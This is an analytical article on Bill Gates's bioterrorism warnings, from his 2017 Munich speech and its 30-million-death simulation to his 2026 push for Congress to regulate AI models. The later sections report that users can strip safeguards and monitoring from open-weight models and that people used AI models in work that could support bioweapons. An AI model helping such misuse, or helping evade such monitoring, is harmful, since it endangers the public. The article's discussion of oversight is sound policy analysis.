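# Bill Gates's warnings about bioterrorism, from Munich in 2017 to AI in 2026

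## What did Gates warn of in Munich, and where did his figures come from?

Microsoft co-founder and philanthropist Bill Gates has warned publicly since 2015 that the world is not ready for a large epidemic. In February 2017 he repeated the warning at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of heads of government, ministers and military officers, and gave terrorism a prominent place in it. He said a fast-spreading airborne disease could kill more than 30 million people within a year, whether it came from nature or from a terrorist. News organisations repeated the figure widely, often in a form he had not used on stage.

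Bioterrorism is the deliberate release of a disease-causing agent by a person or group other than a state. A government's effort to develop biological weapons is a state programme, which the Biological Weapons Convention bans. An engineered pathogen is a virus or bacterium built or altered by genetic engineering. Terrorists could also release a germ found in nature, but Gates's example in Munich was an engineered pathogen, a synthetic copy of smallpox. Vaccination wiped out smallpox in the 1970s, and few people now have immunity to it.

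### A health funder among security officials

Gates, who held no security post, came to the subject as co-chair of the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation, through vaccines, polio and then the Ebola epidemic that began in West Africa in 2014. His best-known early warning was a short TED talk in Vancouver, which Lashinsky reported on 18 March 2015 in *Bill Gates on a global epidemic*. Gates told the audience that if anything killed more than 10 million people in the next few decades, it would most likely be a highly infectious virus and not a war. "Not missiles, but microbes," he said (Gates, 2015, *Bill Gates TED Talk Transcript from 2015*). He mentioned terrorism in only half a sentence, as one possible source of such a virus.

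Bioterrorism got little more attention in his writing of the time. *The Ebola Crisis Was Terrible. But Next Time Could Be Much Worse* (Gates, 2015), a newspaper column published on the day of the talk, does not mention it. *The Next Epidemic* (Gates, 2015), a longer paper, mentions it in passing on the first page and gives it one paragraph near the end, after 10 pages on clinics, laboratories, drugs and transport. In that paragraph, Gates explained that he had chosen to write about natural epidemics, added that advances in biology were making it easier to create pathogens, and referred readers to an essay by Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer.

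By January 2017, a month before Munich, Gates was talking more about deliberate epidemics, though with a caveat that he later dropped. In remarks that appear in Business Insider's *Bill Gates warns that a new kind of terrorism could be coming*, he said it was "very hard to rate the probability of bio-terrorism" but that the potential damage was huge.

### The argument of the speech

The better date for the speech is 18 February 2017, although the foundation's text is dated the 17th. *Bill Gates has a warning about the threat of bioterrorism*, a Washington Post report (Selk, 2017), places the speech on the Saturday, which was the 18th, and the conference's photograph of Gates has the same date (Munich Security Conference, 2017). He was already in Munich on Friday the 17th for a press conference.

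Gates (2017) began *Munich Security Conference*, the text his foundation published, with polio. Of the 125 countries where the disease was once endemic, only Afghanistan, Pakistan and Nigeria had never been free of it. He thought this was no coincidence. War zones and fragile states are the hardest places to eliminate epidemics and among the most likely places for them to start, as Ebola did in Sierra Leone and Liberia, so an audience concerned about conflict also had reason to be concerned about health care.

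Gates then warned that the next epidemic might begin on the computer screen of a terrorist intent on using genetic engineering to make smallpox or a deadly, highly contagious flu. He concluded that governments ignore the link between health security and international security at their peril. Immediately afterward, he gave the figure of 30 million deaths and said there was a reasonable probability of such an outbreak within 10 to 15 years. For listeners who found this far-fetched, he cited the 1918 influenza, which killed between 50 million and 100 million people. He said the absence of a similar outbreak in recent history was not evidence that one would not happen again.

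After a long section on defences (new vaccines, disease surveillance and rehearsals that he called "germ games"), Gates ended by adding deadly pandemics to the world's existential threats. He said that there was only one in his childhood, nuclear war, and that by the late 1990s most reasonable people had added climate change. He said preparing for a pandemic was as important as nuclear deterrence.

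Gates's case for surveillance and faster vaccines depends very little on terrorism. It would stand without the sentence about the computer screen, as he more or less acknowledged when he wrote that most of the protections against a natural pandemic also work against an attack.

On stage, Gates changed the wording of his script on several important points, as a transcript of the speech shows (Gates, 2017, in *Munich Health Security Conference*).

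| Point | Prepared text | As delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorist at a computer | The next epidemic "could originate" there | It "has a good chance of originating" there |
| Death toll | An airborne pathogen "could kill" more than 30 million | It "would kill" more than 30 million, on the evidence of epidemiologists' models |
| Horizon | The next 10 to 15 years | "The years ahead" |
| Overall likelihood | A highly lethal global pandemic in our lifetimes is "almost certain" | Over several decades the chance of a natural or man-made one is "quite significant" |
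| Who could mount an attack | No claim | Formerly only states, now non-state groups as well |

The spoken version makes a stronger claim about terrorism but is vaguer about timing. Gates changed "could" to "a good chance", which is closer to a forecast, and gave no reason for the change. In the last row, which matters most, he told the hall that bioterrorism had once required the sophistication of a nation state and that "the new biology" had put it within reach of others. He cited no case, study or intelligence assessment for this claim, which specialists later disputed. Vice quoted the spoken version, while IBTimes UK's *Bio-terrorism is a bigger threat than nuclear war, warns Bill Gates* used the milder sentence from the script.

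### The simulation behind the 30 million

Gates attributed the death toll to "epidemiologists" without naming any. The number matches a simulation he had been showing audiences since the TED talk. Ezra Klein described the simulation's origin in a May 2015 Vox article, which ILRI's *What keeps Bill Gates up at night?* quotes at length. Gates had paid for a computer model of how disease moves through the modern world, to help his foundation's work on polio. He then used it to ask what a disease that behaved like the 1918 flu would do today.

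In the simulation, the disease reached nearly every urban centre in the world within 60 days, which the real 1918 pandemic had not done. The modellers attributed this to travel, since about 50 times more people cross borders now than did then. More than 33 million people died in 250 days. In a version that Gates presented in 2018, the death toll was about 28,600 after one month, 10.1 million after three and 32.9 million after six.

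Route Fifty's *What Bill Gates Fears Most* (2018) credits the 33 million figure to the Institute for Disease Modeling, a research group that simulates the spread of infections. According to the institute's *What we do*, it is now part of the Gates Foundation. So, as far as anyone can trace the number, the epidemiologists Gates cited in Munich were people whose model he had funded. That is no reason to think them wrong, but it means the figure was not independent of him.

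Other estimates suggest that the figure was not inflated either. In December 2006, Medical Xpress' *Recurrence of a flu pandemic similar to infamous 1918 flu could kill* (2006) reported a separate research team's estimate of 62 million deaths, nearly twice as many. By Route Fifty's population figures, about 2 billion in 1918 and 7.6 billion a century later, the 1918 flu killed at least one person in 40, while the simulated disease killed roughly one in 230. So 30 million is a fairly conservative estimate for a repeat of 1918. It is hard to judge how much of the difference comes from modern medicine and how much from the model's settings, because Gates gave neither a fatality rate nor a transmission rate in the TED talk or in Munich.

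The simulation supports less than the speech implied, though, because it begins with the outbreak already under way. It estimates how many people would die, not how likely an outbreak is. The "reasonable probability" within 10 to 15 years must have come from somewhere else, and Gates did not say where. His time frame also varied. In the 2015 paper he saw a significant chance of an epidemic much more infectious than Ebola within 20 years. In an interview the same year, which supplied the headline of Open Culture's *Bill Gates Describes His Biggest Fear* (2020), he put the chance of a widespread epidemic far worse than Ebola at "well over 50 percent". Both 2015 estimates seem to be his own well-informed judgement, and they concern epidemics in general.

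The modellers simulated influenza of a kind that had already occurred naturally, not an attack. Their model did not include anyone making smallpox, releasing a virus in several cities at once or trying to defeat a vaccine. A deliberate release of something equally contagious might well kill as many people, and in that limited sense Gates could fairly apply the figure to both natural and deliberate outbreaks. But the simulation is not evidence that terrorists could obtain such a pathogen.

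### How the figure became a claim about terrorists

In the script, on stage and again in London two months later, Gates was careful to attach the number to an outbreak caused "by a quirk of nature or at the hand of a terrorist", or words very close to those. Headline writers mentioned only the terrorist. The Munich text also ran under Gates's name as an opinion column, *A new kind of terrorism could wipe out 30 million people*, which gives both causes in the body but only terrorism in the headline. Fortune confused the two causes and had him warning of bioterrorism "whether naturally occurring or manufactured by people".

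The most influential example was probably a Telegraph story of 19 April 2017. Its headline was about terrorists wiping out 30 million people with a weaponised disease such as smallpox, but further down the article Gates gave the figure for either cause (Knapton, *Bill Gates*, 2017). That July, *Ignore Bill Gates* (2017), a critic's reply in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, attacked the headline's claim, stating it in almost the same words.

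### Did he rank bioterrorism above natural pandemics?

Gates did so in interviews, and there the press had better grounds. Later accounts tend to merge his remarks, so it helps to give them in order.

- Before the Munich speech he told the Telegraph that natural epidemics can be extremely large but that deliberate ones "would be the largest of all". Vice and IBTimes UK both quote the interview. Knapton's April article links to an earlier Telegraph story on the same theme, dated 17 February.
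- On 18 February, in the speech, he treated the two causes together and ranked neither above the other.
- On 19 April, ahead of a speech at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, the Telegraph quoted him as saying: "Bioterrorism is a much larger risk than a pandemic." The NZ Herald carried the same remark and also placed it before the RUSI speech.
- At RUSI itself that day, Gates (2017), in *Foreign Aid Is A Vital National Interest*, spoke almost entirely about aid. He repeated the 30 million for nature and terrorist alike, and made no comparison between them.

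Gates's February remark was about the size of the threat. He argued that a nuclear war would probably stop after killing 100 million people, whereas smallpox would keep spreading through a population with no immunity and no real preparations. He gave no estimate to support this. In April he spoke instead of risk, which normally includes likelihood as well as size. His reasons were that advances in biology had made it far easier for a terrorist to recreate smallpox and that essentially nobody was immune any longer. Those advances might make an attack likelier than it used to be, but they do not show that an attack is likelier than a natural pandemic, and Gates gave no probability for either.

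A few sentences later in that interview, he dropped the ranking and described the greatest risk as a natural epidemic or a deliberate one. In another conversation, published on 22 April in The Spectator's *Save aid!* (2017), he said the thing most likely to kill an extra ten million people was "absolutely a pandemic", and he was discussing diseases coming out of countries with weak health systems. One possible explanation is that he thought a smallpox attack would be worse than a natural pandemic if it happened, and spoke loosely when he called it the larger risk. That would fit what he had said in January about how hard it was to rate the probability.

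His comparison with nuclear weapons was similarly loose. In February he compared bioterrorism to a nuclear war that killed 100 million people. In April he compared it to a nuclear "incident", which he thought would kill fewer than 10 million. In the 2018 Route Fifty article, the comparison was to a single bomb on New York. The simulated toll of 33 million is far above that of one bomb and far below that of the war. Headlines that call bioterrorism deadlier than nuclear war therefore rest on his remark about smallpox, for which he gave no figure and said only that it would be larger.

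## What preparations did he urge, and what has become of them?

Gates asked his Munich audience for faster vaccines, drugs and diagnostics, for better disease surveillance in poor countries, and for rehearsals backed by trained staff and military logistics. He recommended these measures against both natural epidemics and bioterrorism because he thought most of the defences were the same.

### Do the same defences work against an attack?

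Once people are falling ill, natural and deliberate outbreaks require mostly the same preparations. In both cases, someone has to notice the cases, a laboratory has to identify the germ, and hospitals have to isolate and treat patients.

The premise is weaker for preventing an attack and for investigating one. Governments can try to stop a terrorist from acquiring a pathogen by using laboratory security, intelligence work and DNA synthesis screening, in which sellers of made-to-order DNA check orders and customers. After an attack, investigators have to find out who did it, partly to prevent a second release, so patients' samples become evidence as well as diagnostic material. Gates proposed no measures of either kind in Munich, apart from a general remark about gathering intelligence on biological threats.

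An attacker can also choose an agent that existing vaccines do not cover. A similar problem arose naturally in 2026, when the Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the Zaire Ebola virus, caused a large epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Doctors had a licensed vaccine against Zaire Ebola but none against Bundibugyo.

So "most" is fair for outbreak response but an overstatement for security as a whole. A G20 panel on pandemic financing later proposed separate funding for the remaining security needs. In the National Academy of Medicine's *Closing the Deal* (2025), it asked richer countries to put 0.5% to 1% of their security and defence budgets into biosecurity, surveillance and rapid countermeasures, partly to prevent deliberate misuse of biological agents.

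### Vaccines in 90 days

A new vaccine typically took up to 10 years to develop and license. Gates wanted that cut to 90 days or less, though on stage he said "a few months". He hoped to achieve this with vaccine platforms, which are reusable methods of making vaccines for different diseases. Developers read the new virus's genome, pick the gene for a part of the virus that the immune system can learn to recognise, and load it into a carrier, such as a harmless virus or a fat droplet containing messenger RNA (mRNA). The recipient's cells then make that part, which trains the immune system. For the next disease, developers change only the gene and reuse the factory process and much of what they know about safety.

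Fortune (2017) reported that Germany, Japan and Norway launched the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) at Davos in January 2017 to build such platforms, with support from the Gates Foundation. Gates said CEPI was starting with $550 million, which he called "just a down payment".

Moderna's platform let it design a Covid-19 vaccine in 36 hours, but no country authorised a fully tested vaccine until 2 December 2020, when Britain authorised the one from Pfizer and BioNTech. That was 326 days after Chinese scientists released the virus's genome. Nearly all of that time went on trials, manufacturing and review, which are still needed when a platform is adapted by swapping a gene. Governments shortened the wait with early public investment, which let companies expand their factories while trials were still running, as two former officials recall in Oman Observer's *Ensuring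 pandemic financing for middle-income countries*.

In 2021 CEPI and the G7 governments adopted a target close to Gates's: safe, effective vaccines within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat, with parallel goals for drugs and tests. The Bundibugyo epidemic tested this target. CEPI's *100 Days into the Bundibugyo response* (2026) reports that the Serum Institute of India made doses for trials within two weeks of getting the materials. The first volunteers received one candidate within 12 weeks and another within 13. Vaccines of the first candidate's type reached human trials in half the time they had taken in the West African epidemic of 2014. But on day 100 both candidates were still in Phase 1, the small early trials that mainly check safety.

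Congo declared the outbreak on 15 May. The first vaccine designed for Bundibugyo entered an efficacy trial 199 days later, on 30 November (Epicentre, *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC*, 2026). By then the country had confirmed 12,366 cases and 6,082 deaths (Xinhua, *First vaccine targeting Bundibugyo Ebola virus enters efficacy trial in DR Congo*, 2026). The virus is rare and the region is at war, which made this a hard test, but researchers had already spent more than a decade on related viruses. A vaccine for a pathogen from a neglected family would probably take longer.

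Even a vaccine that met Gates's 90-day deadline would come too late for about 10 million people, the number already dead by then in his simulation. It could prevent many of the later deaths, but only if factories had enough doses ready and health workers could deliver them at once. CEPI's director of strategy, Lucera (2026), pointed out in *From pandemic to preparedness* that the countdown starts only after someone has detected and characterised the threat, rather than at the first infection.

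Meanwhile the largest funder, the US government, has been pulling back. In August 2025 its health department announced that it would wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said such vaccines did not protect well against respiratory infections like Covid-19 and flu. That is a poor reason to abandon them for epidemics, where preventing deaths matters more than preventing every infection. mRNA is also one of the technologies that best fit Gates's description. Work continues elsewhere, with CEPI paying for Moderna's mRNA candidate against Bundibugyo.

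Drugs and diagnostics are further behind. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) calls the 100-day target "not yet achievable in many areas" and finds that funding has fallen most steeply for treatments. The United States has closed a group of research centres set up to discover antiviral drugs, as well as Project NextGen, its programme for better Covid-19 vaccines and treatments. Diagnostics developers still struggle to get the samples they need to develop tests.

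### Surveillance where outbreaks begin

Gates told the conference that a vaccine is little help if a pathogen has already spread out of control. He asked for stronger basic health systems in the most vulnerable countries, routine surveillance everywhere, prompt sharing of information, and more laboratories, building on the network that already tracked polio.

Much of this has happened, at least formally. Countries adopted a Pandemic Agreement at the World Health Organization (WHO) in May 2025, and stronger international health regulations took effect that September. The Pandemic Fund, which WHO and the World Bank helped found to support poorer countries, has given out more than $1.2 billion in grants, according to DevelopmentAid's *World better prepared for pandemics but gains remain fragile*. The Pandemic Fund (2026) advertises a portfolio of $11.5 billion, but most of that is money from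 other sources provided alongside the grants. The Independent Panel's *Financing Pandemic Readiness* (2025) counted $1 billion in pledges to the fund, half of its $2 billion goal. The United States had promised two-thirds of the pledged money, and the report called the fund's viability uncertain if that share did not arrive.

In September 2026, negotiators were still working on the part of the Pandemic Agreement closest to Gates's request, an annex on sharing pathogen samples and the benefits that come from them (*UK Pledges Up to £100 Million to CEPI*, 2026).

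Aid cuts have run counter to the preparations Gates urged, and the Bundibugyo epidemic started an argument about the effect of those cuts. Before 2025 the United States paid for much of the disease surveillance in eastern Congo. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) closed its Congo mission in 2025. The International Rescue Committee (2026), an aid group, said funding cuts had reduced its work in Ituri, the province at the centre of the outbreak, from five areas to two. Atul Gawande, who had run global health at USAID, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that responders had detected a 2022 outbreak within 48 hours and that one patient had died. The State Department said it was false that the changes had harmed the US response to Ebola.

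Other factors could explain a slow start. WHO blamed medical staff in Ituri for failing to recognise the disease. Standard field tests do not look for Bundibugyo, and samples had to travel more than 600 miles to Kinshasa, according to Michigan Public's *U.S. aid cuts may have delayed detecting this Ebola outbreak* (2026). Estimates of the delay also differ. Officials said in May that the virus had circulated for weeks or months, but CEPI's August brief estimates that under two weeks passed between the first case and the first report to WHO, compared with three months in 2014. If CEPI's estimate is right, the cuts cannot have delayed detection by much.

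The cuts may have done more damage to the response. The Rift Valley Dispatch's *This Ebola Outbreak Is a Nightmare. Are Aid Cuts to Blame?* argues that a current shortage of money is not driving the epidemic, but that earlier responses relied on the American agency's network of local partners, which no longer exists. That seems the most plausible version of the charge against the cuts. The loss of this network also matters for bioterrorism, because new money cannot quickly replace people a community already trusts.

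### Germ games, trained staff and soldiers

Gates wanted germ games, modelled on military exercises, to show how a disease would spread, how people would behave in a panic and what would happen to overloaded roads and phone networks. He also wanted medical staff on call and closer coordination with armed forces, which had flown people and supplies around West Africa during the Ebola epidemic. On stage he added that soldiers could have done more there if they had trained for it. ContagionLive's *Gates Calls for Global Pandemic Prep & Planning* (2018) describes a lecture in April 2018 in which he repeated the call.

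Governments and institutes have since held many exercises. In 2019 the US health department ran Crimson Contagion, which simulated a flu from China that killed 586,000 Americans. That October the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation held Event 201, an exercise about a new coronavirus. In 2021 the Munich Security Conference itself and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation in Washington, co-hosted an exercise on the deliberate release of a pathogen. WHO ran one in April 2025 to test cooperation among more than 15 countries, and CEPI held a tabletop exercise in Seoul in February 2026.

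It has been easier to hold outbreak exercises than to fix the problems they reveal. The Crimson Contagion exercise exposed confusion over which federal agency was in charge and shortages of protective equipment, and both problems remained when Covid-19 arrived a few months later. The Bundibugyo response had a similar but milder problem. CEPI activated six networks of laboratories, manufacturers and researchers within three days of WHO's emergency declaration, but some of the laboratories then had to wait for samples because nobody had settled the cross-border agreements in advance.

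In a November 2021 interview with the British politician Jeremy Hunt, Gates called for a pandemic task force at WHO that would watch for outbreaks and run germ games. One of his examples was a terrorist bringing smallpox to 10 airports. He put the cost at about $1 billion a year. His 2022 book, *How to Prevent the Next Pandemic*, named the team GERM, for Global Epidemic Response and Mobilization. For the same annual cost, it would have about 3,000 full-time staff, including epidemiologists, data scientists, logistics experts and diplomats.

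The nearest thing to GERM is WHO's Global Health Emergency Corps, launched in 2023, which connects emergency workers whom countries already employ. The Corps is cheaper than GERM would be, but its members have other duties and answer to their own governments. Cooperation with the military has also moved slowly. In August 2026, nine years after the speech, *Realising the 100 Days Mission*, which Brown University Pandemic Center wrote with CEPI and RAND Europe, was still exploring how the defence and health sectors could work together.

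### Does the cost argument hold?

Gates told governments that adequate preparedness worldwide would cost an estimated $3.4 billion a year, while the annual loss from a pandemic could reach $570 billion. If $570 billion is the expected loss in an average year, preparedness would pay for itself by preventing about 0.6% of that loss.

The $3.4 billion cost figure matches the top of the range in the World Bank's *People, Pathogens and Our Planet* (2012). The report estimates that 139 developing countries would need $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion in extra spending to bring their control of diseases that pass between animals and people up to international standards. The estimate leaves out wildlife services, for lack of data, and does not cover vaccine research or preparedness in rich countries. The money would therefore pay for most of the surveillance Gates urged but almost none of the vaccine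 work.

The loss figure matches an estimate that economists published in 2016 for influenza alone. Their figure is an expected annual loss, averaged over years with and without a pandemic, but Gates's wording suggested it was the most damage a pandemic could do. About $80 billion is lost income, and the other $490 billion is the value they placed on some 700,000 expected deaths a year. Counting lives is reasonable, but finance ministers may not have realised that 86% of the total was the value placed on deaths rather than lost income.

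Estimates of both the cost of preparedness and the expected loss have changed since. In *Analysis of Pandemic Preparedness* (2022), WHO and the World Bank put the total need at $31.1 billion a year, nine times Gates's figure, including $10.5 billion in new international funding. Covid-19 cost $13.8 trillion in lost output, according to CEPI, and the Oman Observer article gives a 2% to 3% chance each year of another event on that scale. Multiplying the two gives an expected loss of $276 billion to $414 billion a year. The table shows the share of each expected loss that preparedness would have to prevent to break even.

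| Expected loss per year | At $3.4 billion a year | At $31.1 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| $570 billion (influenza, lives included) | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| $276–414 billion (Covid-scale event, output only) | 0.8–1.2% | 7.5–11% |
| $80 billion (influenza, income only) | 4.3% | 39% |
| $30 billion (one $3 trillion pandemic a century) | 11% | More than 100% |

The last row uses the World Bank's 2012 assumption about a severe pandemic. Gates took his cost from one source and his loss from another, and the pairing was about as favourable as he could have found. His conclusion still holds in most of the table, and Covid-19 makes the assumption in the last row look too low. It is a sound bet that preparedness pays, but the claim that it pays if it does almost anything at all was an overstatement.

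The arithmetic doesn't show how much of the loss preparedness prevents. The World Bank's 2012 calculation assumed figures for this, giving an annual return of 14% if the spending stopped one pandemic in five and 44% if it stopped half the mild ones. In *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (May 2026), the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board concluded that the world is not safer from pandemics after a decade of investment. The money was not necessarily wasted, since the board also thinks the risk has grown faster than the spending, but its conclusion is hard to reconcile with the idea that 0.6% would solve the problem.

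### Criticisms of the programme

REPPARE (2026), a research project at the University of Leeds, disputes the high returns that international bodies claim for preparedness and points to other uses for the money. The world spends about $3.9 billion a year on malaria, an eighth of the $31.1 billion. Malaria is certain to kill people every year, so this is a serious objection to the larger budget. It is a weaker objection to Gates's original request, because much of that money would go to clinics and laboratories that also deal with malaria.

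Another complaint is that he relies too heavily on vaccines. Masks, clean indoor air and protective equipment can work against a pathogen nobody has identified yet, which is a great advantage in an attack, but his Munich speech mentions none of them. On stage he did bring up early quarantine. Vaccines also have to reach people, and during Covid-19 rich countries bought up most of the early supply while poor ones waited. In its defence, CEPI says in *Our impact* that COVAX, the vaccine-sharing scheme it co-founded, later delivered almost two billion doses to 146 countries and saved an estimated 2.7 million lives in the poorer ones.

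*Health Security An Integral Part Of International Security, Experts Warn* (Ermert, 2017) reports that Joanne Liu, then president of Médecins Sans Frontières, objected at the Munich conference. She applauded CEPI, but told the governments present that they were strengthening health systems while the war on terrorism allowed attacks on hospitals. "Bombing hospitals is your problem, too," she said. Gates's list of preparations does not address such attacks.

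Gates's foundation is among the largest funders of WHO and helped create CEPI and Gavi, which buys vaccines for poor countries, so one unelected man's preferences strongly influence what the world prepares for. In 2022 Politico and the German newspaper Welt argued in a joint investigation that the foundation and three partner organisations had steered much of the Covid-19 response with little oversight. His defenders reply that he filled a gap governments had left, and in Munich he did ask them for considerably more public money. Some governments still contribute. Ethiopia, Norway and Britain pledged $240 million to CEPI's next five-year plan in September 2026, according to CEPI (2026). But each government that cuts its contribution leaves the system more dependent on private donors.

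## What does he say about AI and bioterrorism, and what does he want done?

In Munich in 2017, Gates proposed almost nothing that would stop a terrorist from acquiring a pathogen, but many of his 2026 proposals aim to do that. He says AI can already help a small group design a disease worse than smallpox, and he wants the US government to control the form in which companies release their most capable models.

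### How his view changed

In July 2023 Gates was still reassuring about AI. Fortune (2023) reported that his essay that month, "The risks of AI are real but manageable", compared chatbots to earlier inventions that had frightened people, such as cars. He mentioned biology only while arguing against a pause in AI development. People who wanted to use AI to design "bioterror attacks" would not pause, he wrote, so the people trying to stop them should not either.

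He also tended to list AI and disease as separate worries. In an interview with Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, Gates named "bioterrorism slash pandemic" as one fear and keeping control of AI as another (Business Insider, *Bill Gates Says Younger Generations Should Be Worried*).

In his January 2026 annual letter, Gates wrote that a non-government group might use open-source AI tools to design a biological weapon, and called this "an even greater risk" than a natural pandemic, according to Fortune (2026). He had said something similar in April 2017, but this time he put it in writing and gave AI as the reason.

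On 26 August he published a much longer essay, *The choices we make about AI now are critical* (Gates, 2026), and gave a round of interviews. The essay covers lost jobs and fraud as well as disease. According to GeekWire, it warns that AI makes it easier to engineer a deadly new pathogen. He told Fried (2026), in *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition*, that biology was one of several risks "flashing either yellow or red". According to Tech Brew, he now believes the risk of bioterrorism is about 50 times that of a natural pandemic.

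That number is hard to reconcile with his earlier estimate. In January 2025 he put the chance of a natural pandemic in the next four years at 10% to 15%, as Fortune (2025) reported. If attacks were 50 times as frequent, the world should expect five to eight of them by early 2029, which can hardly be what he meant. As in 2017, he left it unclear what he meant by "risk", but he may have been thinking of expected deaths. If a natural pandemic killed 33 million people, the toll in his old simulation, and an attack killed a billion, the attack would be about 30 times as deadly. It would then need a 17% to 25% chance of happening in four years for its expected death toll to be 50 times as great. If the attack killed 300 million, the chance would have to be between 55% and 83%. So the figure implies either a very high probability of an attack or an extraordinary death toll, unless he has since lowered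 his estimate for natural pandemics.

Gates gave higher death tolls in September. On NBC's *Meet the Press* on the 27th, he said AI was powerful enough to drive events that "cause a billion deaths". *Bill Gates warns AI is powerful enough to cause "a billion deaths"* (Scribner, 2026) introduced this as a warning that AI could wipe out humanity, although Gates had added that it was "pretty hard to get to 100%". He was speaking of people with ill intent using AI, and the quoted remark does not mention disease. Two days later, on the journalist Ezra Klein's podcast, he said AI could already enable a bioterrorist to kill hundreds of millions, as *'A billion deaths'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported. That is roughly 10 or more times the 30 million he cited in Munich. The Munich figure came from a simulation, but Gates has offered no comparable source for the new numbers.

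He also told Klein that AI had crossed "the bio threshold" early in 2026, along with a similar threshold for cyberattacks (Constantin (2026), in *'The most dangerous thing'*).

On 4 November, at a Financial Times conference on AI, he again used a vaguer comparison, saying that a biological incident involving AI could do far more damage than Covid-19. By then he was directing much of his criticism at the White House. According to 凤凰网's *盖茨批评特朗普政府* (2026), a Chinese report of the event, he said that other countries' efforts mean little unless the United States takes part, and wondered how many bad incidents it would take to change the administration's mind. He made the same point at an Axios summit on 3 December, where he said he hoped such incidents would get the country to "wake up". The next day he published an open letter to the incoming Congress.

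### His argument and the evidence for it

Across these interviews and essays Gates makes one argument, which runs as follows:

1. Designing a new pathogen used to take the resources of a state.
2. The latest AI tools give small groups that ability.
3. Anyone can take an open-weight model, meaning one whose files are free to download, run and modify, and switch off its monitoring.
4. Companies therefore cannot solve the problem by regulating themselves.

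He gives no support for the claim about states, and it is hard to reconcile with his 2017 statement in Munich that "the new biology" had already put an attack within reach of non-state groups. Either that statement was premature, or AI did not create the ability in 2026, though it may have spread it to many more people.

Gates's most important claim is that AI gives small groups this ability, but he has supported it less than his similar claim about computer security. When Klein asked about thresholds, Gates supported the security claim by saying that models were finding bugs in code that people had examined for more than 20 years, which others can check. He described what small groups could now do in biology but gave no comparable example.

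In the December letter, Gates cited as evidence five cases that the AI company Anthropic had published in September, according to Faisal (2026), in *Bill Gates Warns Congress AI Could Enable a 'Large-Scale Bioterrorism Attack'*. In these cases, people had used Anthropic's Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development. The cases show that misuse is a real concern. But the users were scientists, and one was working for a national programme, according to Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*. They were therefore quite different from a small terrorist group with no expertise. Gates also speaks mostly of designing a pathogen, and someone would still have to turn the design into a working weapon in a laboratory.

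His point about monitoring is much stronger, because it follows from what an open-weight model is. When a company runs a model on its own computers, it can refuse requests, keep records and close accounts. Once it publishes the model's files, it can't see what users do with them or take them back. Gates's example of criminals using an open tool again came from computer security. He named ARTEX, an open-source program that probes systems for weaknesses. Faisal reports that investigators have linked it to a hack of South Korean banks.

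His conclusion about self-regulation mostly follows. One company's caution doesn't stop a rival from releasing an equally capable model without it, and Gates said at the Financial Times event that a problem involving several companies falls to government. His argument still has a gap, because an open-weight model can be the route to a biological attack only if it is capable enough. Gates treats "AI" as having crossed that threshold, but the models he named to Klein were releases leading up to Anthropic's Mythos, which the company does not offer for download.

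Gates consistently puts human misuse ahead of AI escaping human control. He told Klein that bad actors were the "imminent risk" and that loss of control was more distant. When people suggested a kill switch to shut down a dangerous system, he explained this order by saying that a switch is of little use against someone quietly getting help from a model that works exactly as its makers intended. To deal with such misuse, he said, authorities need "insight and records of what's being done".

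By November Gates saw the two worries as closer in urgency. He told the Financial Times audience that models getting out of control would soon be a serious concern, perhaps with the next releases from OpenAI and Anthropic. He asked for outside audits of new models, but still ranked biological weapons and cyberattacks as the most urgent dangers.

### Monitored platforms and usage records

Gates told Klein that every AI model needs a supervisory layer of safeguards and monitoring. His most distinctive proposal is that open-weight models should have to run on platforms where governments can check that the safeguards are in place. The models could still be free, and users could still customise them.

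Gates's letter asks Congress to ban the release of "sufficiently powerful" models in any form that lets users remove the safeguards, and to give federal regulators the power to enforce the ban, according to the summary in *Bill Gates urges Congress to regulate AI now* (Fried, 2026). The ban would presumably not cover less capable models.

In practice, a user of a model above the threshold would send requests to an approved data centre instead of running the model on a private machine. The operator would keep the safeguards on and store records of use. Gates told *Meet the Press* that developers should have to build in such records so that authorities can see how people are using the models. The records might reveal a worrying pattern while someone is still planning an attack, and would give investigators a trail to follow after one.

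A lot depends on where Congress sets the threshold, which "sufficiently powerful" leaves undefined. A threshold based on general capability would cover many models that are no use to a bioterrorist, and could miss a small model trained specifically for biology. A test of biological ability would measure the risk more directly, but someone would have to design it and keep it up to date. Gates has asked for common benchmarks for judging safeguards and monitoring, but testing how well a safeguard works does not show which models need one.

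Gates presents the proposal as a way to keep open models, and it would keep them cheap and adaptable. But people could no longer download the most capable ones and run them themselves, so those models would not be open-weight in the usual sense.

### The rest of the programme

The letter proposes seven steps, three of which relate to biological attack. The other four cover Congress's own use of AI, public services, jobs and children. Stan (2026), in *Bill Gates wants Congress to vet AI models and favour hiring people*, lists the steps in Gates's order.

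| Step in the letter | What Gates asks for | How it bears on an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | One office in the executive branch to direct AI policy | Settles who is in charge |
| 5 | Safety evaluations shared before release, powers for regulators, incident reports | Keeps dangerous abilities from reaching the public unexamined |
| 7 | Stronger biological and cyber defences, with an AI-based early warning system | Detects an attack sooner |

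Gates wants a single office because responsibility is scattered. He wrote that it is often unclear "who has the lead on bioterrorism defense". The Crimson Contagion exercise exposed the same confusion in 2019, before AI was a factor. A new office might fix this, but unless Congress also takes powers away from the existing agencies, it might become one more agency claiming to be in charge.

The letter's proposal on testing is fairly modest. Companies would have to share their safety evaluations with the government before releasing their most advanced models. That alone would not make the evaluations independent, since a company could still choose its own tests. The outside audits he asked for in November would go further.

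Of his proposals, the early warning system is the closest to what he urged in 2017. At the Financial Times event, he described large-scale monitoring of air, sewage and blood to catch an outbreak that AI may have helped to cause. This proposal depends least on his disputed claims, because the system would also catch natural outbreaks and be worth having even if AI added very little to the threat. Its weakness is that it can detect an attack only after someone has released the pathogen.

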